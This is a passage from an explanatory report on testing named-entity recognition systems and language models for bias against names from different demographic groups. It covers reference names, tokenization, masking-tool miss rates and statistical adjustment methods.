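CoreNLP therefore missed at least one name in more than half of the sentences containing that name. This is only a bound, and its accuracy on the worst names may have been much lower. For example, CoreNLP's figures would fit a hypothetical distribution in which nine of the 121 names have an accuracy of about 0.12 and the rest have 0.95. ELMo's figures would fit another hypothetical distribution, with 28 names at about 0.65 and the rest at 0.95.

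These standard deviations cover all the names together, so they don't show how much of the spread lies between demographic groups. The total variance is the variance between the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest values. If CoreNLP's 0.220 came entirely from differences between groups, its best and worst group averages would be at least 0.44 apart. A gap of 0.18, like the one between GloVe's White and Hispanic male averages, could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.09.

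The ECDFs show each group separately and would resolve this, but Mishra and colleagues published them only as plots, as they did the share of each group's names below the OOV name. Readers can therefore compare the curves in general terms but can't get exact percentages for the lower tails.

### ELMo's worst names

Jana, Santiago and Salma were among the worst cases for even ELMo, which mislabelled them as places. Santiago is also the capital of Chile and often appears in the news, which could explain that error, but Jana and Salma are much less familiar as place names.

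In a database built from text, this kind of mistake does more damage than a missing label because it leaves out a person and also adds a place that doesn't exist. Later stages may then attach other facts to that place.

ELMo's relatively even results suggest that character-level information helps with unfamiliar names, but the comparison with GloVe can't prove it because ELMo also adapts each vector to the sentence. *Multicultural Name Recognition For Previously Unseen Names* (2024) provides more direct evidence. In that study of names from 103 countries, a model given both characters and whole words outperformed models given only words.

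### Why less prejudiced vectors didn't help

Mishra and colleagues found that the debiased Numberbatch vectors didn't solve the problem, even though Numberbatch should have had an advantage in this test. ConceptNet's developers had chosen many of the Hispanic and Muslim names because Numberbatch covered them, and they used almost the same lists to check their vectors for prejudice.

The developers' check measures how strongly each stereotype word, such as "criminal" or "studious", is associated with each group's names. For each word, it takes the strongest association and subtracts the average over the groups. A low result means that the word isn't tied much more closely to one group than to the others. Vectors can pass this check and still give an NER system too little information to recognize Salma as a person.

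Luminoso, the company that created Numberbatch, had written about its method that "it's easy to over-promise about things like this". The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of debiasing, because Numberbatch and GloVe also differ in their sources. A cleaner test would train the same NER system on one set of vectors before debiasing and again on the same set after debiasing.

### Capital letters and training data

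In English, a capital letter in the middle of a sentence is a strong sign of a name, so Mishra and colleagues repeated the test with the names in lower case. This matters for a company like Twitter, whose users often omit capitals. It also helps to separate recognizing a name from relying on its capital letter, since a system can mark "Shaista" as a name just because of the capital S, without having learned anything about the name itself.

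BERT didn't remove this dependence. In the master's thesis *Evaluating Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition through Robustness Testing*, Mathews (2025) tested BERT models trained on CoNLL-2003 and on OntoNotes, a more varied text collection. Notable sources of error included names that are also ordinary words, such as Mark and Will, and overreliance on capitals. The models trained on CoNLL-2003 depended more on surface features such as capitals.

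Mishra and colleagues also counted how often names from their lists occur in NER training data. Such counts can show that a system had few examples from some groups, but not that the lack of examples caused the errors. GloVe and ELMo were trained on much larger collections of text before the NER training began. A name that is absent from CoNLL-2003 may have been common in those collections, or may have appeared mostly as the name of a place. To test whether the lack of examples caused the errors, researchers could add sentences with the missing names to the NER training data and see whether accuracy improves.

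### Limits the researchers acknowledged

The researchers used only single-word names. News reports usually introduce people by their full names, and a surname gives a system more evidence, so "Salma Hayek" is probably easier to recognise than "Salma" alone. The results apply best to later mentions by first name and to informal writing, where people often leave out surnames. The restriction to single words also excludes names such as Mary Ann, and the test doesn't measure whether a system finds all the parts of a longer name.

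The lists also go back to the 1990s, so they include many names that parents now rarely choose. The test covers only English. German capitalizes every noun, so a capital letter is much weaker evidence that a word is a name, and Arabic has no capital letters. A system's errors in those languages could fall on quite different names.

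## The out-of-vocabulary name as a reference, and its alternatives

In "Salma paid with cash", an NER system can recognize Salma as a person from the rest of the sentence, because only people pay with cash, and from whatever it learned about the word "Salma" in training. Mishra and colleagues used their out-of-vocabulary (OOV) name to separate these two kinds of evidence. The name has no learned word vector, so the system must rely on the rest of the sentence.

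A real name should score higher than an out-of-vocabulary (OOV) name, because the system can use what it learned about the name as well as the rest of the sentence. Suppose a real name has an accuracy of 0.60. If the OOV name scores 0.30 in the same sentences, the sentences are hard for the system and what it learned about the real name helps. If the OOV name scores 0.93, something the system learned about the real name is lowering its accuracy, and a developer should look at how that name appears in the training text.

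Other experiments support the idea that a familiar word can outweigh its context. In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared versions of a GloVe-based system trained on CoNLL-2003 news text. The full system had an F-score, which combines missed names and false alarms, of 91.0 out of 100. A version that used only the words themselves scored 77.2, and one that used only the context scored 59.8.

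Agarwal and colleagues also built a version with separate adjustable weights for the word and its context. The average weight on a name's context was 0.906 whether the system got the name right or wrong. The weight on the word was 0.831 for correct answers and 0.651 for errors, and they concluded that such systems rely too much on the word. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021) tested models on ambiguous names in sentences where the context should determine the name's type. Every model tested favoured the name's usual type.

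### Two ways to make an unseen name

For the systems they trained, Mishra and colleagues used the unknown-word token, a single entry that stands in for every word without its own vector. For the ready-made systems, they used a made-up name, "Syedtiastephen". They don't state how they handled ELMo, which can produce a vector for any string.

| System | Reference | Accuracy on the reference, templates |
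|---|---|---|
| spaCy, small | "Syedtiastephen" | 0.08 |
| spaCy, large | "Syedtiastephen" | 0.30 |
| Numberbatch | unknown-word token | 0.47 |
| GloVe | unknown-word token | 0.76 |
| ELMo | not stated | 0.93 |

Unlike the unknown-word token, "Syedtiastephen" has a spelling, and it contains two real names, one of which, Syed, is on the study's list of Muslim men's names. According to *Multi hash embeddings in spaCy* (2022), spaCy represents a word by its normalised form, first character, last three characters and shape (its pattern of capitals and other characters). "Syedtiastephen" and the common English name "Stephen" both start with S, end in "hen" and have a capital followed by lower-case letters. They therefore share three of the four features, although both spaCy models still did badly on the made-up name.

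The unknown-word token also measures more than context. GloVe and Numberbatch had the same system design, training data and templates, yet their references are 0.76 and 0.47, so the sentences can't explain the difference. It depends partly on which vector the programmer assigns to unknown words. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, gave missing words the average of all the GloVe vectors.

Capitalisation also affects the reference. When Mishra and colleagues put the names in lower case, GloVe's accuracy on the OOV name fell from 0.76 to 0.0001. The reference therefore measures how well the system uses capitalisation as well as context to handle an unknown word.

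A system could also score 1.00 on the OOV name without using the context. Every blank in the templates is a person, so the system would only need to label all unfamiliar capitalised words as people. The templates contain no sentences that would reveal this, such as "The flight to X leaves in two hours", where X has to be a place.

### What the share below the reference can tell

ELMo's accuracy varied less from name to name than any other system's. Its average for each of the eight groups is below its reference of 0.93, so every group has at least one name below the reference. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, ELMo's mean of 0.881 and standard deviation of 0.126 also imply that at least about a tenth of all the names, and possibly many more, are below it.

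In the small spaCy model, by contrast, the reference of 0.08 is lower than every group average, and a name falls below it only if the model fails to recognise it in more than 92% of its sentences. By this measure, a name with an accuracy of 0.90 in ELMo counts as harmed by what the model learned, while a name with 0.10 in the small spaCy model does not. Ranking systems by the share of names below the reference would therefore penalise ELMo for handling unfamiliar names well.

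The comparison makes more sense within one system, because all the groups have the same reference. With GloVe, both White groups averaged 0.97. If names count equally, no more than two of the 15 White women's names can be below the reference of 0.76, since three would pull the average below 0.97. Hispanic men's names averaged 0.79, only 0.03 above the reference, so having vectors for these names barely improved GloVe's accuracy on average. But with an average of 0.79, anywhere from 0 to 13 of the 15 names could be below the reference.

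Ties with the reference can also change the count. ConceptNet has no vector for five of the 16 Black women's names, so the Numberbatch system treats them as unknown words. They should score the same as the reference, or nearly the same if the system also uses spelling. Mishra and colleagues' strict count leaves out exact ties, but a standard ECDF would include them. If all five names tied exactly, including them would add 31 percentage points to the group's share.

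### One string has its own error

A single made-up name is a sample of one. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, provide a useful test of how much that matters. They took a standard English test set and replaced every person's name with the word "Dodo", to find out how far three NER systems could get by context. In other versions they used names from a generator with settings for different countries. These are the F-scores for persons:

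| Names in the test set | Stanza | spaCy | SparkNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| "Dodo" | 93.0 | 91.5 | 83.0 |
| Generated, United States | 88.2 | 92.1 | 90.5 |
| Generated, Thai women | 80.8 | 83.6 | 80.6 |

The American names score 4.8 points below "Dodo" in Stanza and 7.5 points above it in SparkNLP. A tester using "Dodo" as the reference would conclude that learned knowledge of American names hurts Stanza and helps SparkNLP. It is at least as likely that SparkNLP has trouble with the word "Dodo", a result that Vajjala and Balasubramaniam call strange. The Thai names score lowest in all three systems, but their shortfall against "Dodo" ranges from 2.4 to 12.2 points.

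"Syedtiastephen" may have a similar quirk in the spaCy models, and one string is not enough to tell. Another disadvantage is that the paper has been online since 2020, so the name may be in the training data of language models that use web text.

### Why current models have no unseen words

Older systems looked up each word in a fixed list and had no vector for a word that wasn't on it. Current language models use a tokenizer, which divides text into subword tokens. A common name may be a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. Every token has a learned vector, so any string a tester invents carries some learned information.

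The same name can be a single token in one model and several tokens in another. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) points out that BERT has a single token for "Nancy", while RoBERTa and GPT-2 split it into "N" and "ancy".

The closest substitute for an OOV name is a reserved token, a vocabulary entry that doesn't stand for any word. Agarwal and colleagues replaced each word in turn with one to see how well BERT could do from context alone. Its F-score on CoNLL-2003 fell from 92.5 to 51.6. They inserted the token only in testing, so some of the fall may have occurred because BERT had not been trained on gaps of this kind. People who use a commercial model through its ordinary interface usually can't enter such tokens.

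### Who gets a whole token

If a model's tokenizer splits some names into more pieces than others, a test that swaps names can change the number of pieces as well as the group people associate with the name. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) measured how the number of pieces varies by running 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter registration records, through the tokenizers of 12 language models. Some of the models share a tokenizer, so the 12 produce eight distinct patterns of splitting.

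Only 23,095 of the names, under 5%, are a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 are a single token in all 12. The number per tokenizer ranges from 4,998 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 20,020 for Aya-Expanse. A name is counted if any of eight variants of capitals and leading spaces is a single token, so a name such as Will can qualify through the ordinary word "will". When Nayeem and Rafiei required a capital and a leading space, as a name has in the middle of a sentence, GPT-5's count fell from 13,575 to 6,769.

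For the comparison of groups they kept 7,469 fairly common names with a strong statistical link to one group. The share with a single token in at least one tokenizer was:

| Names associated with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 35.1% | 64.8% |
| Asian people and Pacific Islanders | 35.6% | 57.3% |
| Hispanic people | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Black people | 12.1% | 25.2% |

Common, short names are more likely to get their own token, so frequency and length could explain part of these gaps. Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for both with a logistic regression. Black names still had 0.42 times the odds of White names of being a single token, and Hispanic names had 0.47 times the odds. If a White name has a 50% chance of being a single token, a Black name of the same length and frequency has a chance of about 30%. Asian names had 1.55 times the odds of White names, and men's names had 3.36 times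 the odds of women's.

The adjustment measures a name's frequency by the number of Florida voters who have it, but developers build tokenizers from text, where names appear at different rates. If news and web pages mention men more often than women, men's names will be more common in that text than in the voter rolls, so some of the remaining gap may be a frequency effect that the regression couldn't remove. Whatever the cause of the gap, the tokenizer is unlikely to split the names on a tester's two demographic lists in the same way.

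### Does the number of tokens change what a model does?

An and Rudinger tested this with BERT and multiple-choice questions about social situations, where the person's name shouldn't affect the answer. They recorded which wrong answers the model chose for each of 686 names, then tried to tell two sets of names apart from those records. If the model treated the names alike, this would work about half the time. It nearly always worked, both when the sets differed in demographic group but had the same number of tokens and when they differed in number of tokens but belonged to the same group. The effects were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2. An and Rudinger conclude that both factors matter, although the number of tokens also correlates with how common a name is.

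Nayeem and Rafiei controlled for more variables. They formed 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one that splits into two or three tokens. They chose both names in a pair from the same demographic group and matched them closely on frequency, length and strength of association with the group. They used half of the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to take it.

The researchers gave three small models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B) the same application or patient note with one name or the other, followed by the words "In one adjective, [name] seems". They then estimated from a middle layer which adjectives each model favoured, and weighted each adjective by how strongly it fitted the task. In a fellowship application, for instance, "excellent" counts for more than "promising".

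| Task | Middle layer: single-token minus split name | Output: single-token minus split name |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, promise | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring, competence | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Clinical assessment, concern | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending, trustworthiness | 0.051 | 0.081 |

In the middle layers, single-token names had the stronger association on all four tasks. At the output, the gap for fellowships was indistinguishable from zero, and the gaps for hiring and clinical assessment had reversed. So a tester can't assume that single-token names get better treatment at the output.

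One model also accounts for most of the gap in the pooled figures. On fellowships the gap was 0.366 for Qwen, 0.026 for Llama and 0.001 for Ministral, so Qwen contributes more than 90% of the average.

Nayeem and Rafiei couldn't observe how often each name occurred in the models' training text, so they treat tokenization as a predictor of the differences rather than their proven cause. When they shifted the models' internal representations of names along the measured directions, later choices between two candidates moved as expected. This shows that the models use those directions, but not that splitting a name creates the difference.

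They advise evaluators to check every name in the tested model's tokenizer, then either balance the lists by number of tokens or report results separately for single-token and split names. This takes little effort, and any name-swap study of a current model should do it.

### Choosing a reference for the question

Since no string is truly unknown to a current model, a tester has to decide what the reference is for. The main options answer different questions:

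| Reference | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of invented names | Do real names do better than plausible names the system hasn't met? | Invented names still carry associations |
| Rare real names, matched on length and tokens | Does a gap between groups remain when the names are equally unfamiliar? | Nobody outside the developer may know how often a name was in the training text |
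| Curve of the best-served group | How far behind are the other groups? | The gap also closes if the best-served group gets worse |
| Threshold set by the task | How many items does the system serve too badly to be useful? | Someone has to justify the threshold |
| Human performance | Is the information needed for a right answer available? | People have their own gaps in knowledge |

For matched rare names, the scoring rule in Nayeem and Rafiei's study is a good starting point. It adds up the differences between two names, and the pair with the lowest total is the best match:

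score = |difference in log count| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in race share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

The race share is the proportion of a name's bearers who belong to its main racial or ethnic group, and the gender share is defined the same way. With natural logarithms, two names are 0.69 apart if one has twice as many bearers as the other, which is almost as much as a difference of three letters. Nayeem and Rafiei matched names within a group. To compare groups, a tester would pair names across them, keep the shares as measures of how strongly each name signals its own group, and require paired names to have the same number of tokens. Counts from a large text collection would be better than counts of voters, for the reason given above.

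Using the best-served group's curve as the reference requires no extra names or outside standard, and any distance between two ECDFs can measure the gap. But the gap can shrink while a system gets worse for every group. This happened to the gap between averages in the retrained gaze system.

A task threshold is the most useful reference for someone deciding whether to deploy a system. In speech recognition, for example, researchers have counted the speakers for whom a system gets at least half the words wrong. The tester should base the threshold on how serious errors are in the application.

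Human performance is an obvious standard but a hard one to use. Agarwal and colleagues hid a word in each of 220 news sentences and asked people whether it was the name of a person, place, organisation or something else, or not a name. People were right in 17 of the 20 sentences where a context-only system had been right, but in only 47 of the 200 where it had been wrong. Most of those 200 sentences don't contain enough information to classify the word, so it would be unfair to blame a system for failing on them.

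People aren't an upper limit either, since BERT with the word hidden was right in about half of the system's 153 errors that people couldn't resolve. When people can see the names, their accuracy depends on how familiar the names are. In *A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition (NER) in Conversational Music* (2023), annotators marking artists and works in music requests did worse, too, on names that were new to them and to the model. If a tester recruits annotators who know mostly English names, the human reference will have the same kind of bias as the system.

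### Building a panel of invented names

A panel replaces the single made-up name with several dozen. It is the closest successor to the OOV name, and it takes little more work than choosing one string. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Generate strings that look like names. *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (2020) reports that replacing the names in training data with random strings severely reduced accuracy on unseen names, so systems depend on names having a regular form. Random letters would set the reference too low. One method is to recombine parts of real names. Another is a pseudoword generator, such as the one used for *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)* (2024).
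2. Remove the failures by hand. The researchers in that study deleted invented words that were too close to a real English word or too far from any. For names, a tester should also search for real people, places and products. "Syedtiastephen" would fail this step, because two whole names are visible in it.
3. Balance the associations. *MacBehaviour* (2024) describes experiments in which language models used feminine pronouns more often for invented names like "Corla" than for ones like "Corlak". An invented name can sound female, or Arabic, without belonging to anyone. The tester can mix the endings in one panel, or build a separate panel for each name group from parts of that group's names.
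4. Match the real names on length, capitals and number of tokens, in the tokenizer of every model under test.
5. Put the invented names into the same templates as the real ones, and add sentences in which the blank is a place or an organisation.
6. Plot the panel's ECDF alongside the groups' curves. Publish the procedure with the names, so that others can make a fresh panel once the old one has found its way into training data.

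The extra sentences in the fifth step guard against a change in the system's guessing habits. In *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), researchers asked a Qwen model whether two records referred to the same person. With English prompts, it did 28 points worse on matching pairs in Devanagari script than on those in Latin script. The gap shrank to 5 points when they repeated the test with 600 invented people, whose names they had recombined from parts of real Marathi names. But the model was answering "different" to almost every pair of invented people, so it failed on matching pairs in both scripts, which left little room for a gap. The smaller gap was therefore not good evidence that the model's knowledge of real names had caused most of the original one. The researchers noticed this only because they had included pairs for which "different" was the right answer.

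To illustrate how to report a panel, suppose 50 invented names have a median accuracy of 0.76, a 10th percentile of 0.60 and a 90th percentile of 0.88. In a group of 20 real names, two are below 0.60, six are below 0.76 and nine are below 0.88. A tester who used only one of the invented names would have about an 80% chance of picking one between 0.60 and 0.88. The reported share of real names below the reference could then be anything from 10% to 45%.

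The panel also shows what share of names to expect below a given accuracy. By definition, half of the invented names are below the panel's median, but only 30% of the real ones are, so familiarity with the group's names improves accuracy in the middle of the range. A tenth of the invented names and a tenth of the real ones are below 0.60, so the group's names do no better than invented ones at the low end. If a second group had five of its 20 names below 0.60, unfamiliarity alone would be an unlikely explanation, and the tester should check whether the system is treating those names as places or ordinary words.

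## Which names fail in later name-swap tests, and why

Later name-swap tests covered thousands of names, and most of the tests found gaps between name groups. The names that fail most often tend to be rare, very short, or the same as a place name or an ordinary English word. Some groups have more of these names than others, which explains part of the gaps, but none of the tests completely separates the causes.

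### How large the gaps are

Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, compared girls' and boys' names from US baby-name records for 1880 to 2018. They put each name into nine short templates, such as "[name] is a person", and ran five NER systems: Flair, CoreNLP and three sizes of spaCy. For each year, they calculated the share of names that each system failed to label as persons, both with equal weights and with each name weighted by the number of babies who received it.

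In the test sentence "[name] is a person", girls' names had the higher weighted error rate in every comparison. When all names were weighted equally, there were four marginal exceptions. The weighted result means that common names failed too. Flair labelled Charlotte as a place, although 12,940 American girls born in 2018 have that name. The five most common girls' names from 2018 that Flair got wrong had 39,471 bearers in total, compared with 20,930 for the five most common boys' names it got wrong.

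Masking software finds personal details in a text and removes them, so a name it misses stays visible. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, tested Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud Data Loss Prevention and Microsoft's open-source Presidio on 32 templates from customer-service chats. Their first names came from US mortgage applications and New York City birth registrations. From the mortgage data they drew two sets in which the groups' names were about equally common in the US population. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each system missed the name.

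| Source | Group (number of names) | Google | Amazon | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, matched set 1 | Black (20) | 18.1 | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| | Hispanic (172) | 12.4 | 28.4 | 24.7 |
| | White (1,000) | 18.5 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| Mortgages, matched set 2 | Asian and Pacific Islander (441) | 51.2 | 38.2 | 29.2 |
| | White (1,000) | 18.6 | 25.3 | 25.8 |
| New York births, not matched | Asian and Pacific Islander (165) | 43.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
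| | Black (226) | 56.3 | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| | Hispanic (389) | 34.2 | 20.1 | 21.2 |
| | White (592) | 29.2 | 26.9 | 25.9 |

Google's system missed Asian and Pacific Islander names far more often than White names in both sources. Amazon's did so in the mortgage data, but in the New York data it missed White names more often. A company that tested only one list of names could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about Amazon's system.

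US privacy rules require hospitals to remove names from medical records before sharing them. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine systems on this task, including general NER libraries, commercial services and tools made for medical records. The study used 16 sets of 20 first names and 20 last names, which differed in gender, race, popularity and the decade when the names were popular. For each set, the researchers made ten copies of each of 100 hospital notes and filled them with random full names from the set, producing 16,000 notes in total with 116,160 mentions of names.

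Recall, the share of those mentions that a system found, ranged from 0.629 for spaCy to 0.974 for Flair. Xiao and colleagues measured a gap by averaging the distances between each group's recall and overall recall. The gap by race ranged from 0.000 for Philter, a rule-based tool, to 0.045 for NeuroNER, a neural network trained on medical records. The largest gap by popularity was 0.032, in Amazon's service, and no gap by gender exceeded 0.013.

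These figures are smaller than the recall gaps they summarize. For example, if three racial groups have the same recall and the fourth group's is 0.12 lower, the measure gives 0.045. Philter missed about a fifth of the mentions in every racial group, so its score of zero does not indicate good recall.

### Tests of language models

Many studies of names and language models, such as *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), test which names a model prefers for a given sentence and don't measure accuracy. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed accuracy test in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, first released in 2025. They collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For instance, "Adomite" is a real surname, and adamite is a mineral.

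Each name went into five two-sentence templates that would suit either a person or the other kind of thing, such as "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site." The researchers compared the results with those for 200 popular American first names. They tested 12 language models and two other tools, of which the table shows six:

| Recall | Place-like | Organisation-like | Mineral-like | All ambiguous names | Popular names |
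|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.996 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.993 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.981 |
| Flair | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.965 |

GPT-5 found almost every popular name but did worse on the ambiguous ones than Flair, a much older and smaller system. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash reach an overall recall of 0.92 to 0.93, with no false detections. Both models still miss 7 to 8% of names, but the best models no longer show the large failures in the table.

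The templates also make the test harder than ordinary text. Untrained volunteers classified only 66% of a selection of the ambiguous names as persons, and they mistook 40% of real places, minerals and other things for persons. The selection favoured names that the models often got wrong, so the volunteers' results aren't directly comparable with the models'. But they suggest that some of the sentences don't make clear whether the name refers to a person.

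A prompt that told Gemini 2.5 Flash to consider unusual names and gave one worked example raised its recall from 0.78 to 0.95. Much of its shortfall therefore came from its default guess about unfamiliar words, which a prompt can change. But the example closely resembled the test sentences, so a developer who didn't know about the weakness would probably gain less.

Rare names remain a known weakness in newer masking tools. OpenAI (2026) says its Privacy Filter may miss "uncommon personal names" and "regional naming conventions."

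A single missed mention can reveal who a masked document is about, so a test can also count the documents with at least one miss. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) does this for software that removes race-related information from case narratives before prosecutors decide on charges. An early version of the researchers' tool leaked at least one such detail in 30.0% of cases. Even a system that finds 95% of the mentions of a name will miss at least one in 40% of documents with ten mentions, if its errors are independent.

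### What the curves would have added

Mansfield and colleagues report averages for each group, along with a few of the best and worst names. An ECDF for each group would show whether Google's 51.2% miss rate for Asian and Pacific Islander names comes from about half of the names or is spread over all of them. Readers would also need a second plot with templates as the items, because the average miss rate varied from 6% to 100% between templates. If a system misses every name in one template, no name can score above 31 out of 32.

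Xiao and colleagues calculated recall for each name but published mainly averages for the 16 sets. A curve with 20 first names would be coarse, but it would show whether two or three names caused a set's low average. In the baby-name study, a curve for "[name] is a person" would give no more information than the average, because each name has only one trial and its accuracy is therefore either 0 or 1. Combining the nine templates would give each name one of ten possible accuracies.

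Pham and colleagues publish the distribution across names of a measure called consistency, which is 1 minus the variance of a name's five results. A name that a model always finds and a name that it always misses both get the highest consistency, 1.0. The chart therefore can't show the lower tail of accuracy, although the same five results per name would be enough to draw an ECDF of it.

GPT-5 must have missed at least about 40% of the mineral-like names in all five templates. Its average accuracy on these names was 0.12, and a name found in even one template has an accuracy of at least 0.2, so it can have found at most about 60% of them.

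### What puts a name in the lower tail

The systems more often missed first names that have a second meaning. Mansfield and colleagues identified these names using WordNet, a database of English words. The systems missed them in 42% of trials, compared with 24% for other names. Major, Royal, Young and Said were among the names missed most often. In the hospital notes, the two full names with the lowest recall were An Dizon and An Son, whose first name is also an English article.

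The five most common girls' names that Flair got wrong were Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora, and it labelled all five as places. The boys' names it got wrong were more mixed, including Christian, Roman and King as well as Jordan. The gender gap that Mehrabi and colleagues found may therefore be partly a gap between names that are also place names and names that aren't. Repeating the comparison without place names would test this.

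Language models also have trouble with people's names that double as place names. Pham and colleagues tested part of Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use its Claude models. The model is prompted to leave names out of its summaries, but about 7.6% of the summaries of simulated conversations containing popular names still included the name. Most of those names were also places or organisations, such as Austin and Virginia.

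Whether the wrong label matters depends on the use. Masking software that removes both people and places will hide Charlotte's name anyway.

Most of the nine systems did worse on less popular names in the hospital notes. Xiao and colleagues also found that the systems recognised the least popular White names better, on average, than more popular Asian names. The way they chose the least popular names weakens this as evidence that rarity doesn't explain the racial gap. They used names given to exactly five babies of one gender in the 2000s. The girls' list includes Glenn, Lyle and Heath, and the boys' list includes Nicki and Marti. Glenn is rare as a girl's name but common in English text, so it probably appeared often in the systems' training data.

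Pham and colleagues measured how frequent each ambiguous name was by its number of Google search results. Recall rose with frequency for organisation-like and bacterium-like names. For most models, recall on mineral-like names rose at first and then fell among the most frequent names, likely because search results count every use of a word, including uses that don't refer to a person.

The three masking tools did best on names of six or seven letters and worse as names got shorter. The hardest Asian and Pacific Islander names in the mortgage data were Man, My, In, Do and So. These names are both short and common English words, so it's impossible to tell from them which property caused the errors.

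Most systems in the hospital study did better when a name matched the gender implied by the surrounding text, as with a woman's name after "Mrs." spaCy was an exception, and the confidence intervals were wide. Some notes were hard whatever name was used. In two of the hardest, names appeared among long lists of medication, with few clues that they belonged to people.

### Does the group explain the gap?

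An NER system usually works from the letters of a name, the surrounding text and what it learned in training, with no record of the person's race. If a gap between groups remains after an analyst adjusts for name frequency and length, it must come from chance or another property that differs between the groups' names. The adjustment helps a developer choose a remedy, but it doesn't excuse the gap. If a system misses Asian names because they are short, the people with those names still lose their privacy.

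The simplest adjustment is matching, which compares only names that are alike in other respects. Before matching, the average count per name in the mortgage study was 488 for Asian and Pacific Islander names and 41,060 for White names. Matching removed most of that difference, but Google's system still missed 51.2% of the matched Asian and Pacific Islander names and 18.6% of the matched White names. So rarity in the population can't explain the gap, although rarity in training text might. Length doesn't fully explain it either, since Asian and Pacific Islander names had higher miss rates than White names at almost every length.

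Google missed Black names 27 percentage points more often than White names in the unmatched New York data, but slightly less often in the matched mortgage data. Name frequency could explain this difference, though the sources also differ in other ways. The New York names belong to children born from 2011 to 2018, and the matched set has only 20 Black names, all fairly common.

Regression uses all the names and estimates the effect of several properties at once. For a name-swap test, the model could be:

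log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × group + b₂ × log frequency + b₃ × length + b₄ × second meaning

Here b₁ estimates the difference between two groups' names after controlling for frequency, length and whether the name has a second meaning. Nayeem and Rafiei used a similar model to study which names get their own token.

The equation assumes that a second meaning lowers accuracy equally in every group, but Mansfield and colleagues found a larger drop for Black names. The miss rate for Joy, which they classed as an Asian name, was 60% lower than for Blessing, which they classed as Black. An extra term for the combination of group and second meaning would allow for this. Because the equation describes typical accuracy, it can also miss a difference confined to the lower tail.

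Reweighting adjusts the whole curve. Take an invented test in which names are either common or rare:

| | Common names | Common names below 0.5 | Rare names | Rare names below 0.5 | All names below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5% |
| Group B | 8 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 35% |

Common names make up 80% of group A and 40% of group B. To give B the same mix as A, multiply the weight of each common name in B by 0.80 / 0.40 = 2, and the weight of each rare name by 0.20 / 0.60 = 1/3. The share of B below 0.5 becomes

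0.80 × 1/8 + 0.20 × 6/12 = 0.20

The gap falls from 30 percentage points to 15, so half of it came from B's larger share of rare names. Using the same weights at every step adjusts B's entire ECDF. The result can be fragile, however, because B's one failing common name now accounts for half of the 20%.

### When no comparable names exist

None of these methods works well if one group has no names of a certain kind. Xiao and colleagues ranked first names by how many people in the whole US population had them, and every name in the top category was associated with White people. They could compare races only among names of medium popularity, which they defined as ranks 400 to 8,000, and could study the effect of popularity only among White names.

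Their data therefore can't show whether a Black name as common as Emily would be as easy to recognise. Matching and reweighting can't help, because the data contain no such names to pair or give more weight to. A regression would produce an answer, but only by assuming that the pattern among less common names continues. Even the medium category is so broad that one group's names could lie mostly near rank 400 while another's lie near 8,000.

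The test of second meanings has similar problems. Xiao and colleagues compared a few White, Black and Asian names that are also English words, and found that the racial gaps mostly remained. But the names weren't equally ambiguous. The White names included Sydney and Faith, while the Asian names included Can and Long, and a system has much more reason to read "Can" as an ordinary word than to read "Faith" as one.

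### Changing the names in the training data

Retraining gives more direct evidence of cause because researchers control which names a system sees. Xiao and colleagues retrained spaCy and NeuroNER on medical notes filled with 160 names. One version used a diverse selection from all 16 sets, and the other used only very popular names. They tested both on other names from the 16 sets.

| System and training names | Recall | Gap by race | Gap by popularity |
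|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, original | 0.623 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| spaCy, diverse names | 0.950 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| spaCy, popular names | 0.737 | 0.094 | 0.127 |
| NeuroNER, original | 0.953 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| NeuroNER, diverse names | 0.978 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| NeuroNER, popular names | 0.865 | 0.065 | 0.118 |

Both gaps were much larger in the versions trained on popular names alone. Both versions of each system learned from the same kind of notes, so the choice of names is the most likely cause. The diverse list added both rare names and names from several racial groups, so the experiment can't show which addition mattered more.

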